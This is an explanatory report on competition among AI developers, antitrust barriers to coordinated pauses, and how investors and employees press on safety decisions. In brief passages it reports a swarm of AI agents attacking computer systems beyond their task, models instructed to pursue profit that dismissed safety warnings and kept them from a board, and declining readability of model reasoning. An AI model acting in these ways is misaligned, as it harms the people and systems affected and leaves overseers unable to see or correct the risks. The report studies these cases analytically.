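More teams usually mean more danger, because a team that will probably lose anyway has less to lose by taking risks. But more teams can reduce the danger when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own skill level, because the best of many teams is then likely to be skilled enough to win without taking risks. With µ at 10 and e at 1, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 1.3% to 0.5%.

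In the model, lower enmity between developers always improves safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the model with one way to lower the stakes, in which developers promise to give away much of any extraordinarily large profit. A company that would keep less of the profit from winning has less reason to cut corners on safety.

The effect of information is more surprising, since the teams are safest when they know nothing. Today's developers are probably closest to the last column, because they can test each other's models on the day of release but not before.

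In this model, a team acting alone can reduce the risk more than talk of a race to the bottom suggests. Suppose one of the two teams in the 50% case publicly commits to complete safety. Its rival no longer has to fear being undercut, so the rival does best by raising its own safety from 0.5 to about 0.82. The careful team now wins only a third of the time, but the chance of disaster falls to about 12%, and the careful team's expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.33. Armstrong and colleagues don't work out this case, but it follows from their assumptions. The commitment has to be binding, though. Once the rival has raised its safety, the careful team would do better by secretly cutting its own, and a rival that expects this won't raise its safety in the first place.

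A real company also needs money to keep competing, so one that loses two races out of three might not survive to enter a fourth.

### When cooperation is rational

Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield treated the race between AI companies as a problem of trust in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They described a collective action problem, in which all the companies would gain if they cooperated but each believes it is better off not cooperating (quoted in Felstead, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, 2026). Askell and her colleagues argue that whether a company should cooperate depends on how much it trusts the others to cooperate and on four payoffs: what it gains if everyone cooperates, what it loses if it cooperates alone, what it could gain by cheating, and how bad the outcome is if nobody cooperates.

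In the two-team race, if both teams promise complete safety and one cheats, the cheat's expected payoff rises only from roughly 0.50 to 0.54, while the honest team's falls to roughly 0.33. In a single race, even that small gain is a reason to cheat. But developers release one model after another, and a developer caught cheating could expect its rivals to stop cooperating, which would lower its expected payoff by 0.25 in every later race. So even selfish companies could keep such an agreement if they can see whether the others are keeping it.

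*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing is not in a racer's own interest, because it raises the racer's own risks, may bring smaller benefits than it seems to, and makes opponents more likely to race too. This contradicts the usual view that the situation is a prisoner's dilemma, where racing is the better choice whatever the opponent does. The point about opponents is most convincing for a few rivals who watch each other closely, which describes the frontier developers fairly well.

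### Races where safety can pay

In the 2013 model, the only benefit a team gets from precautions is a less dangerous AI. Later models are less bleak. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers race over many rounds, and safe development is both slower and more expensive. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds the chance that a developer that skips precautions is found out, in which case nobody adopts its product and it earns nothing.

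Suppose two developers share a $10 billion market in proportion to their speed. Precautions cost $1 billion, and skipping them doubles a developer's speed. If both are careful, each earns $4 billion. If only one skips the precautions, it takes two-thirds of the market, or $6.7 billion. Leaving aside disasters and any prize for finishing first, and assuming a developer that is found out earns nothing, skipping is more profitable unless the chance of being found out is above 40%.

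This depends on customers leaving once they find out. If exposure cost the developer only a tenth of its sales, it would still earn $6 billion, and skipping would pay even if exposure were certain. ChatGPT's weekly users more than doubled in the eighteen months after the flattery episode, so the smaller loss looks more realistic, at least for consumers. Business customers may be less forgiving, since in Tsoy's model they pay more for safer AI.

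In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development in a race against an opponent. They responded to the opponent's earlier choices, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. Their appetite for risk alone did not explain this. Players in a game have no regulators, staff or reputation to worry about, so we can't infer much from the experiment about how large the effect would be in a company. But it suggests that a developer may become less cautious if it loses its lead.

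### The race to the top

Anthropic argues that competition can also improve safety. Amodei gave his fullest account of this "race to the top" in November 2026. He argues that other companies can adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, and that publishing detailed analyses of risk helps the public and governments oversee the industry. He also argues that responsible practices attract staff, and he describes this mechanism most concretely. When a candidate accepts a job because of some practice at Anthropic, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media.

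He admits that although a leading company has more influence over the others, it also speeds up the whole field by staying ahead.

The best evidence for the theory is the spread of safety frameworks, the published policies in which developers state which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December, Google DeepMind in May 2024, and Meta and xAI in 2025. The order fits Amodei's account, but some evidence also supports Dubach's suggestion that regulatory pressure may have been the cause. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Meta and xAI, promised to publish frameworks in time for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta published its framework a week before that summit. Governments probably influenced the later frameworks more than job candidates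 did, though Anthropic had given governments an example to point to.

Other practices have spread too. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in a 2025 pilot, which *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) cites as an example of joint safety testing. Altman quickly promised to match Anthropic's offer to outside evaluators.

Companies have been less likely to copy their competitors' more expensive practices. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI never copied OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI has sold ads despite Anthropic's refusal to run them.

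Competition may also weaken companies' incentive to make their models' reasoning readable. Many models work through a problem in writing before they answer, which gives people a chance to spot a bad plan. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面*, reports that two Google DeepMind researchers, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, found a worrying decline in this transparency in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They thought competition could discourage companies from improving it and that regulation could help. Their findings call for some caution because they work for a competitor.

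So the race to the top seems to work mainly for practices that cost little revenue and take little time. Even for these practices, the evidence is largely Amodei's own account, which outsiders can't check because he doesn't say which practices spread through job candidates.

### What company heads say about the race

The claim that no company can slow down alone was common in 2026. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier developers signed a statement (available from Reece) that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". In June, Anthropic's research institute wrote that a pause by one company would change which company led without giving society a way to decide what to do next. The institute expected Anthropic to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

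Amodei turned this into a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behavior. He changed his mind about slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

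His plan has three steps:

1. Each developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that others can verify what it promises.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei argued that coordination could buy time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and he thought even one or two extra years would greatly reduce the risk. This makes the plan easier for companies to accept, but it would also let the leading company keep its lead. Anthropic was in the lead at the time and, as Karpf noted, was preparing to sell shares and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf accepted that Amodei's concern might be sincere,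 but did not want the industry to police itself.

Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, all expressed agreement on the day the essay appeared (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Hassabis had already called for an AI standards body in July (Deutscher, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*). Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, was more guarded. He said that capabilities must not run ahead of safety and that Amodei's proposal was worth considering, but that the companies still had to discuss how to carry it out.

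OpenAI CEO Sam Altman accepted that a greater focus on safety would have a cost, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). He said in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) that safety, not business pressure, had to determine how fast OpenAI moved. At the New York Times's DealBook conference on November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, he said he didn't know whether Anthropic's approach was safe and called for more caution in the race (Katz, *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*, 2026).

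He may well have meant it, but doubts like this also keep a race going. Felstead notes that if each developer thinks it is more careful than the rest, each will conclude that it should carry on. In the 2013 model, such distrust has the same effect as enmity, because the worse a company expects a rival's AI to be, the more risk it will take to build its own first.

#### Explanation or excuse?

If competition is what stops companies from slowing down, a company with a lead should be willing to give up some of it. Anthropic has done this to a limited extent. On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. It would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026)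 describes both measures. The delay makes Anthropic's talk of competitive pressure more believable, but it also shows that a company can slow down alone for at least six weeks.

Hours later, Altman called for limits on how far superintelligent AI could surpass people, but insisted that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI". *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want developers to agree on these limits, with safeguards in place before each step up in capability. The proposal requires nothing of OpenAI until other developers agree.

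Competitive pressure reasonably explains why no company stops for a year, but it is a weak justification for skipping a two-week test. If a company head cites the race without saying how long a delay the company could withstand, outsiders can't tell whether the claim is that competition rules out a long pause or even a short test.

### What competition law allows

AI companies that don't want to slow down alone could agree to slow down together, but in the United States such an agreement may be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits for competition against their harms. But they treat a few kinds as illegal in themselves ("per se"), whatever the justification. An agreement between competitors to limit output is a standard example, and a joint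 pause looks a lot like one.

Felstead's 2026 article applies this to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause work on it and notify the others, who would pause work on similar models until the problem was understood and fixed. The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies bind themselves:

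| Design | Legal risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each developer signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, which triggers the pauses | Moderate, because one company's failed test still stops another's work |
| Developers sign a pausing agreement with one another | High, because a court may treat it as a limit on output |

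Firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating would make a pause work, but they would also prove that an agreement exists. In the two-team race, cooperation was rational only if the teams could detect each other's cheating, and antitrust law makes it risky for companies to set up that kind of monitoring.

A safety justification might not protect a company, even under the rule of reason. An association of engineers once argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous work, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic when the danger is catastrophic and falls on outsiders. Still, a company's lawyers would have to warn it of years of litigation and triple damages.

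Subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini brought such a case six days after Amodei's essay. They accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of agreeing to slow down, largely through the public statements of September 12, and said this would make their subscriptions less valuable. According to Huamani, they do not object to a company slowing down by itself. A few friendly posts were enough to prompt the suit, though they are weak evidence of an agreement, especially since Legg said days later that the companies still had to work out the details.

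Companies can cooperate on safety without agreeing to limit output. Felstead's 2025 paper lists joint safety tests, reports of accidents and near misses, exchanges of research methods and common technical standards. Many developers already share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit whose members in 2025 included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta but not xAI. Such cooperation also carries some legal risk, especially if companies exchange commercially sensitive information such as launch dates, but it is much easier to defend than a pause.

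American officials have not said clearly which collaborations between competitors antitrust law allows. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had joint guidelines on such collaborations until 2024, and opened an inquiry into new ones in February 2026. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research center, told them they should focus mainly on whether a collaboration is likely to harm consumers, not on whether competitors coordinate in some formal sense. In April, the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief said he wanted America to be a giant in AI but did not want companies to break the rules on sharing information, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

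Amodei had asked for a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to start building confidence in its safety, which makes antitrust law a weaker excuse for OpenAI than for a company that says the law prevents it from acting. Companies later sought a broad exemption to cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse". Like the administration's term "moat-digging", this criticism reflects a suspicion that the leaders want protection from competition. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also doubted the companies' sincerity, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Republican Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world"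 in which he would agree to an exemption.

It is reasonable to suspect that a safety pause agreed between AI companies is a cartel, because both restrict output and both could raise the participants' profits. One way to tell them apart is by who decides when the pause starts and ends. Companies that decide this themselves can extend the pause for as long as it is profitable, but they have less room to do so if an outside body decides using published tests.

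The White House chose a softer approach, an accord that six companies signed on September 29. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as a call to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

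Felstead considers a law from Congress the cleanest solution, though an unlikely one for now. If a statute required every developer to stop when a model crossed a certain threshold, the companies would be obeying the law rather than conspiring. It would also remove the incentive to cheat that undermines a voluntary pause, provided the penalty exceeded what a company could gain by being first.

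## How do investors, suppliers and employees with shares press on safety decisions?

An AI developer also has to satisfy its shareholders, suppliers and employees. The suppliers and employees are often shareholders too, because developers raise money from the companies that rent them computers and pay staff partly in shares. A safety decision that lowers profit makes their shares worth less, and some of these shareholders can reverse the decision.

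### Amoral drift

Companies tend to shed social commitments under market pressure. Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, the economists who named this "amoral drift", explained it without assuming that shareholders are greedy. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (Hart and Zingales, 2017), a company can make $100 without polluting, or $150 while causing $60 of damage to other people. Polluting is worse for society, which gains only $90 from it. A shareholder who feels responsible for the choice counts some fraction, λ, of the damage as a personal loss, and votes for the clean option if

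clean profit > dirty profit − λ × damage

With these numbers, λ has to be more than 5/6. Suppose every shareholder cares at least that much, so the clean option would win any vote. The company can still end up polluting (the bid prices here are illustrative):

1. Investors expect the company to stay clean, so all its shares together are worth $100.
2. A bidder who cares only about money offers to buy any shares at a price that values the company at $120. The bidder adds that, after winning a majority, it will force out the remaining shareholders at a price based on $110.
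3. Each shareholder owns too little to affect the outcome, and so doesn't feel responsible for it. If the bid fails, those who sold can buy their shares back more cheaply. If it succeeds, they have avoided the lower price. Selling is better either way.
4. Everyone sells. The bidder switches to the dirty method and makes $30.
5. Managers who want to keep their jobs see this coming and drop the costly commitment first, so the bid never has to happen.

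The process doesn't work in reverse, because a public-spirited bidder would have to pay $150 for a polluting company that would earn only $100 once it was clean. Anyone tempted to do this would also prefer that someone else take the loss.

Hart and Zingales thought this threat had already weakened in the United States. Delaware's courts have made it hard to force shareholders out at a much lower price, and defenses known as poison pills effectively require a bidder to first win a vote in which shareholders do feel responsible. They expected some drift to continue because, in their view, many directors mistakenly believe the law requires them to maximize the share price.

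The threat of a takeover is even weaker for frontier developers. Hart and Zingales cite Google and Facebook as companies whose founders kept control through shares with extra votes. A nonprofit controls OpenAI, and a trust and the founders choose Anthropic's directors between them. If takeovers were the only cause of amoral drift, these companies would be fairly safe from it.

### Superstakeholders

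*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic left themselves open to commercial pressure from "superstakeholders", meaning their employees and the technology companies that supply their computing power. Both companies limited the power of ordinary shareholders but gave these groups large stakes. Ordinary shareholders who disagree with the board can sell their shares or complain, but superstakeholders, who have the same interest in profit, can also cripple the company by leaving.

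Young AI companies have little choice but to offer employees shares, because they can't pay the most sought-after researchers in cash alone and banks are reluctant to lend to them. Shares change employees' attitude to risk. Someone on a salary alone usually prefers a stable employer, because they may lose their job if a gamble fails and gain little if it succeeds. Employees with shares profit if the gamble succeeds, and skilled AI developers can easily find another job if it fails.

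Microsoft was in a similar position at OpenAI. It was the largest outside investor and also ran the servers. Altman once said that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut it off.

### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

The best-known test of this theory took place at OpenAI over five days in November 2023. On paper, few boards were better protected from investors. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) reports that the nonprofit's directors fully controlled the for-profit business and apparently owned little or none of it. Microsoft held 49% of the business and had committed up to $13 billion, but had no seat on the board. OpenAI warned every investor that it would be wise to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

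At noon on Friday, November 17, four of the six directors told Altman on a video call that they were removing him as chief executive and as a director. The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; Tasha McCauley of the RAND Corporation; and Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive. The sixth director, Greg Brockman, who chaired the board, was not on the call and resigned in protest. The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. It said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it.

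Microsoft had only a few minutes' notice of Altman's removal. It publicly said it remained committed to OpenAI but privately pressed for his return, as did Thrive Capital and other investors. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company die. One director replied that the company's destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission".

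On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, and told staff that it stood by its decision. Microsoft then announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research team. The next day, 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati signed, and so did Sutskever, who had helped to remove Altman. On Wednesday the board gave in. Altman returned as chief executive, every other director except D'Angelo left, and Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings.

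#### What the employees stood to lose

OpenAI employees had few chances to sell their shares, and the crisis threatened the next one. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reports that outside investors were pulling out of deals to buy employees' shares and considered marking the company's value down to zero. A sale to Thrive went through in February 2024, valuing OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. Employee shares worth $1 million at the old price were worth about $2.8 million at the new one, and might have been worth nothing if the company had collapsed.

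Microsoft's offer made the threat to leave believable. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified about the offer in 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit purpose. According to The American Bazaar, Microsoft finished the legal work for a subsidiary that could take in Altman, Brockman and many of the staff within 24 hours. Courthouse News reports that Nadella also wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI. In messages from the days after the dismissal, Microsoft executives and Altman discussed candidates for OpenAI's new board, according to GeekWire.

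According to California Insider, Toner testified that Microsoft's offer to hire everyone "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission. Until then, the worst that could happen if the directors refused to give in was that the company would be destroyed, which at least one of them thought might be consistent with the mission. After the offer, refusing would have moved the same people and much of the same work to Microsoft, where the nonprofit would have had no say.

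Employees also had motives besides money for signing. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she signed because she feared the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety, according to a news report on Sarkari Forms. Sutskever said he had changed sides because otherwise "the company would be destroyed", according to Calcalist. Loyalty to Altman probably mattered too. McCauley testified that the board heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

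The letter also resembled the takeover bid that Hart and Zingales describe. Once a few hundred colleagues had signed, one more signature made no difference, so nobody needed to feel responsible for the outcome. But anyone who refused risked being left at an empty company with worthless shares.

#### How far safety was the reason

The board's public statement didn't mention safety. Fried and Reiter conclude from press reports that the directors acted at least partly because they thought Altman was launching products too hastily and telling them too little, which could create safety risks. The board had learned of ChatGPT's release only afterwards. Personal friction may also have contributed, as Altman had clashed with Toner over a research paper of hers that criticized OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's.

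The 2026 testimony was mostly about Altman's honesty. McCauley said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). She also doubted that the nonprofit was really overseeing the business, and she expected the stakes for safety to rise. Murati complained that Altman told different people opposite things (Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). Sutskever, who had set out his complaints in a 52-page document, called Altman's conduct "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI (97.9 WEVE).

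Murati gave the testimony most directly about safety. She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviewed models before release. She said this was wrong and that she did not believe he was telling the truth (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*). If she is right, honesty and safety were hard to separate, because directors who rely on the chief executive for information can't tell whether anyone has done the tests if that information is false.

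These witnesses had their own interests. Murati and Sutskever both left to start companies that compete with OpenAI. But Sutskever still owned a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sutskever Says His OpenAI Stake Worth About $7 Billion* (2026), so he could lose a lot of money by damaging the company.

Safety was therefore part of the reason, but the board never told employees about a particular danger. They had to choose between a chief executive they knew and directors who wouldn't explain their decision. The episode is strong evidence that superstakeholders can overturn a board's decision, but weaker evidence that they would overturn one made openly for safety. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* describes its own account of what drove the events as speculation.

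Fried and Reiter draw a different lesson. They argue that directors with a mission can go too far, in addition to the usual worry that they will give in to investors. On their account, OpenAI's board nearly wiped out the investors and got the opposite of what it wanted, because Altman stayed and the researchers with the strongest reputation for caution eventually left. Both readings could be right. A board that had prepared its case, warned its main supplier and explained itself to staff might have won, but it would still have needed the consent of the supplier and staff. Altman has said that although the board could legally fire him, "in practice it didn't quite work", and he called this a governance failure (California Insider).

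### The stakes after Anthropic's listing

Anthropic's staff now have far more money at stake than OpenAI's did in 2023. After Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, NPR estimated that the company's 5,300 employees held stakes worth $232 billion in total, and that each of its seven co-founders held more than $20 billion. That is an average of about $44 million per employee, or at most about $17 million for each non-founder if the total includes the founders' stakes. Many will have much less, because people who joined early usually received more shares. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day.

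Roberto Tallarita, who teaches at Harvard Law School, expects pressure from shareholders to affect Anthropic's decisions. He told NPR that if the company makes a decision that is good for safety but bad for profit, its share price will react, which gives investors a reason to press it. He also said that founders and employees could unite against the trust that elects most of the board. Tallarita had applied the idea of amoral drift to OpenAI soon after Altman's return, and argued that a company serious about its social purpose must limit the power of executives as well as investors (Board Agenda, 2023).

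A stock market listing also makes the financial effect of caution visible. When a private company delays a model, nobody knows how the delay has affected its value until it next raises money. If Anthropic were listed and its shares fell 5% after it announced a two-month delay, employees would know that evening that together they had lost about $12 billion. The fall might be temporary or have another cause, but it would still make the next delay harder to propose.

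Fortune reported in October that the founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares. If a founder holds $20 billion in shares, a 5% fall would wipe out $1 billion, but only $200 million of that would be the founder's own money. The pledge weakens the personal motive, but a founder who wants to fund good causes still has a reason to want a high share price, and may find it easier to justify than personal gain. The pressure could be stronger on newer employees, whose shares might pay for a house and who could sell only a tenth of them on the first day.

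### Can wealth make people freer to object?

Amodei drew the opposite conclusion from the listing, which he said "only strengthens our resolve to do the right thing". He was talking about the company's finances, but his argument may apply to individuals too. Someone with $10 million in the bank can refuse an order or resign without worrying about money. Hart and Zingales mention that morality may be a "normal good", which people want more of as they get richer.

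The effect of employees' shares depends partly on whether the company can still take them away. OpenAI's former exit agreements are the clearest example. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize it, and that those who refused or broke the promise could lose their vested equity. Vested equity is shares that employees have already earned, so OpenAI was threatening to take back past pay. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, refused to sign, although he said the equity made up most of his family's wealth.

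After the report, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he hadn't known about the clause and was embarrassed by it. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promises not to criticize the company. Even if OpenAI never used the clause, people who expected it to would have kept quiet. Anthropic had put similar promises in some severance agreements, and said in July 2024 that it was removing them.

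These agreements gave the people who knew most about OpenAI's safety practices a reason to keep quiet that grew stronger as the share price rose. A stock market listing weakens this control because employees can sell their shares for cash, which the company can't easily take back. A listing doesn't help with unvested shares, which employees usually lose when they leave.

Employees' freedom to leave does little for safety if the company can replace them. Campbell testified that OpenAI eliminated both of its teams working on long-term safety, and that about half of her own team left instead of taking other jobs there. Their departures did not stop OpenAI, and left fewer people inside who might have objected. The 2023 letter worked because nearly everyone signed it at once and had somewhere else to work. Employees could use the same power to stop a dangerous release, but they have not yet acted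 on that scale over a safety decision.

### Pay and debt tied to safety

If shares give employees the wrong incentive, a company could change how it pays them. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* proposes performance share units, which are share awards whose size depends on results over a period, typically three years. Employees would receive more shares if the company met its safety goals and fewer if it had accidents. Companies already tie some executives' pay to carbon emissions or staff diversity in this way.

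The chapter raises two main doubts about tying pay to safety. First, safety is hard to measure, so whoever measures it has great influence over everyone's pay, and a board that has itself drifted away from safety shouldn't have that influence. The chapter suggests an outside referee similar to Anthropic's trust. Second, a company can use an award that pays out in three years to penalize staff for a data leak, but not for a research decision that leads to a disaster in ten, and few recruits would wait ten years to be paid.

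People whose pay depends on having few accidents have a reason not to report them. A safety bonus also has to be large compared with the shares people already own. Suppose an employee has $10 million in ordinary shares and will receive a $500,000 bonus if the company meets its safety goals. A risky launch that raised the share price by 10% would earn that employee $1 million, twice the lost bonus.

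The chapter also considers two kinds of debt. A company never has to repay a corporate social responsibility bond if it meets the bond's social goals. "Flexible low yield paper" is low-interest debt that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission, leaving existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company. Either would make drifting from the mission expensive for the people who might push for it, and the company could use the cash raised to pay staff who would otherwise want shares.

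The main obstacle to social responsibility bonds is finding buyers. A buyer loses the money if the company behaves well, so buying one is close to donating. OpenAI has said that donations, and even investments with capped profits, can't cover the cost of building AGI. The penalty would also have to be very large. Repaying $1 billion would cost Anthropic less than six days of revenue at its third-quarter rate, a weak deterrent if the alternative is holding back a major model for two months. Someone would also have to decide whether the company had abandoned its mission, which is no easier than measuring safety.

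### Telling an AI model to pursue profit

All these remedies assume that people dismiss risks because they own shares. But a decision-maker that owns nothing may dismiss risks simply because it has been given a goal. In *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026), Eric So of the MIT Sloan School of Management tested this on language models, which companies increasingly use to read internal reports and decide what managers should see.

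In So's study, eight models acted as assistant to the finance chief and board of an invented maker of cleaning products. Each model read one document containing an ambiguous warning and an in-house expert's reassurance. In one of the three documents, workplace accidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters but were still below the number that required a report to the board. The other two concerned near misses on the night shift and a chemical on the borderline between two hazard categories.

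In this experiment, So ran every model with three versions of its instructions. The first gave the model no particular goal. The second made maximizing profitability its main objective and told it neither to escalate routine matters nor to miss serious risks. The third also spelled out the costs of both mistakes. No version told a model to play down danger. Each combination was run 50 times, for a total of 3,600 trials. A panel of three models, including one of the eight being tested, judged whether each answer had dismissed the warning.

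| Instruction | Change in share of warnings dismissed | Runs that recommended telling the board |
|---|---|---|
| No stated goal | (baseline) | 74.4% |
| Maximize profitability | +6.8 points | 60.5% |
| Maximize profitability, with the costs of both mistakes | +5.4 points | 66.0% |

The models acknowledged the danger in more than 99% of runs, but how they reasoned about it changed with their instructions. Without a stated goal, they argued in 56% of their written reasoning that escalating made financial sense, for instance because an accident would cost more than an investigation. Under the profit instruction, this fell to 46%, while the share in which they used profit to dismiss the warning rose from 24% to 36%. So compares this to motivated reasoning in people, who tend to find arguments for the conclusion they already want.

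The effect varied widely between models. OpenAI's o4-mini and xAI's Grok 3 Mini dismissed warnings over 15 points more often, while Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3 barely changed. With so few models, the average result is somewhat fragile, and one of five statistical checks fell just short of the usual standard (p = 0.060). The models are also small or older. In a preliminary follow-up, the effect on o4-mini shrank from about 20 points to 3 when it reasoned for longer, so the effect may be smaller in today's stronger models.

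The experiment shows that the goal changed the models' judgment, but because So chose borderline cases, it doesn't show that they were wrong to dismiss any given warning. When the danger was obvious, every model escalated it whatever the instruction. In a second study on four models, "maximize efficiency" and "maximize growth" each raised dismissals by 9.7 points, slightly more than profit did. A safety goal changed almost nothing, which So takes as evidence that the models weren't simply following orders, though they may already have been treating safety as their default. Adding safety to the profit goal may not remove the effect, since dismissals were still 6.4 points above the baseline, a difference on the edge of statistical significance.

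## What happened to safety in other industries when profits were under pressure?

AI developers are too new, and have had too few serious accidents, for anyone to measure how financial pressure affects their safety. Economists who studied decades of records from factories, airlines and nuclear plants found more injuries and accidents at companies under financial pressure. The one important exception is American nuclear plants, which do not seem to have become less safe when profit-seeking owners took over.

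### Pressure to meet a forecast

Analysts forecast how much each listed company will earn per share, and investors can punish a company for falling just short. eBay's shares dropped 22% after it missed a forecast for late 2004 by one cent, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017). Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, examined whether more workers get injured when managers try to avoid falling short. They matched injury records from 2002 to 2011, collected by the US workplace safety regulator (OSHA), with the finances of 868 companies. They focused on companies that met the forecast or beat it by at most two cents a share, since managers in that position have often had to take steps to raise earnings by the last few cents.

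At companies that just met their earnings forecasts, the median workplace had 4.24 injuries per 100 employees, compared with 3.69 at the other companies, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*. After allowing for other differences between the companies, Caskey and Ozel found a gap of 5% to 15%. Among the companies that just met their forecasts, injuries were more common where each worker produced more and where managers had cut discretionary spending, which includes training and supervision.

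The study's main weakness is that companies don't publish what they spend on safety, so it estimates that spending from broader budgets. It also infers whether a company was under pressure from whether it met its forecast. A company that cut corners on safety and still missed its forecast is counted as not under pressure, which would make the estimated effect too small. On the other hand, a rush of orders could raise both profits and injuries even if no manager was thinking about the forecast.

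The link between just meeting forecasts and higher injury rates was weaker where injuries cost the company more. Among the companies that just met their forecasts, injury rates were over 6% lower at workplaces with a large union presence and 4.8% lower in states with expensive injury insurance. They were also lower at companies that depended on government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk.

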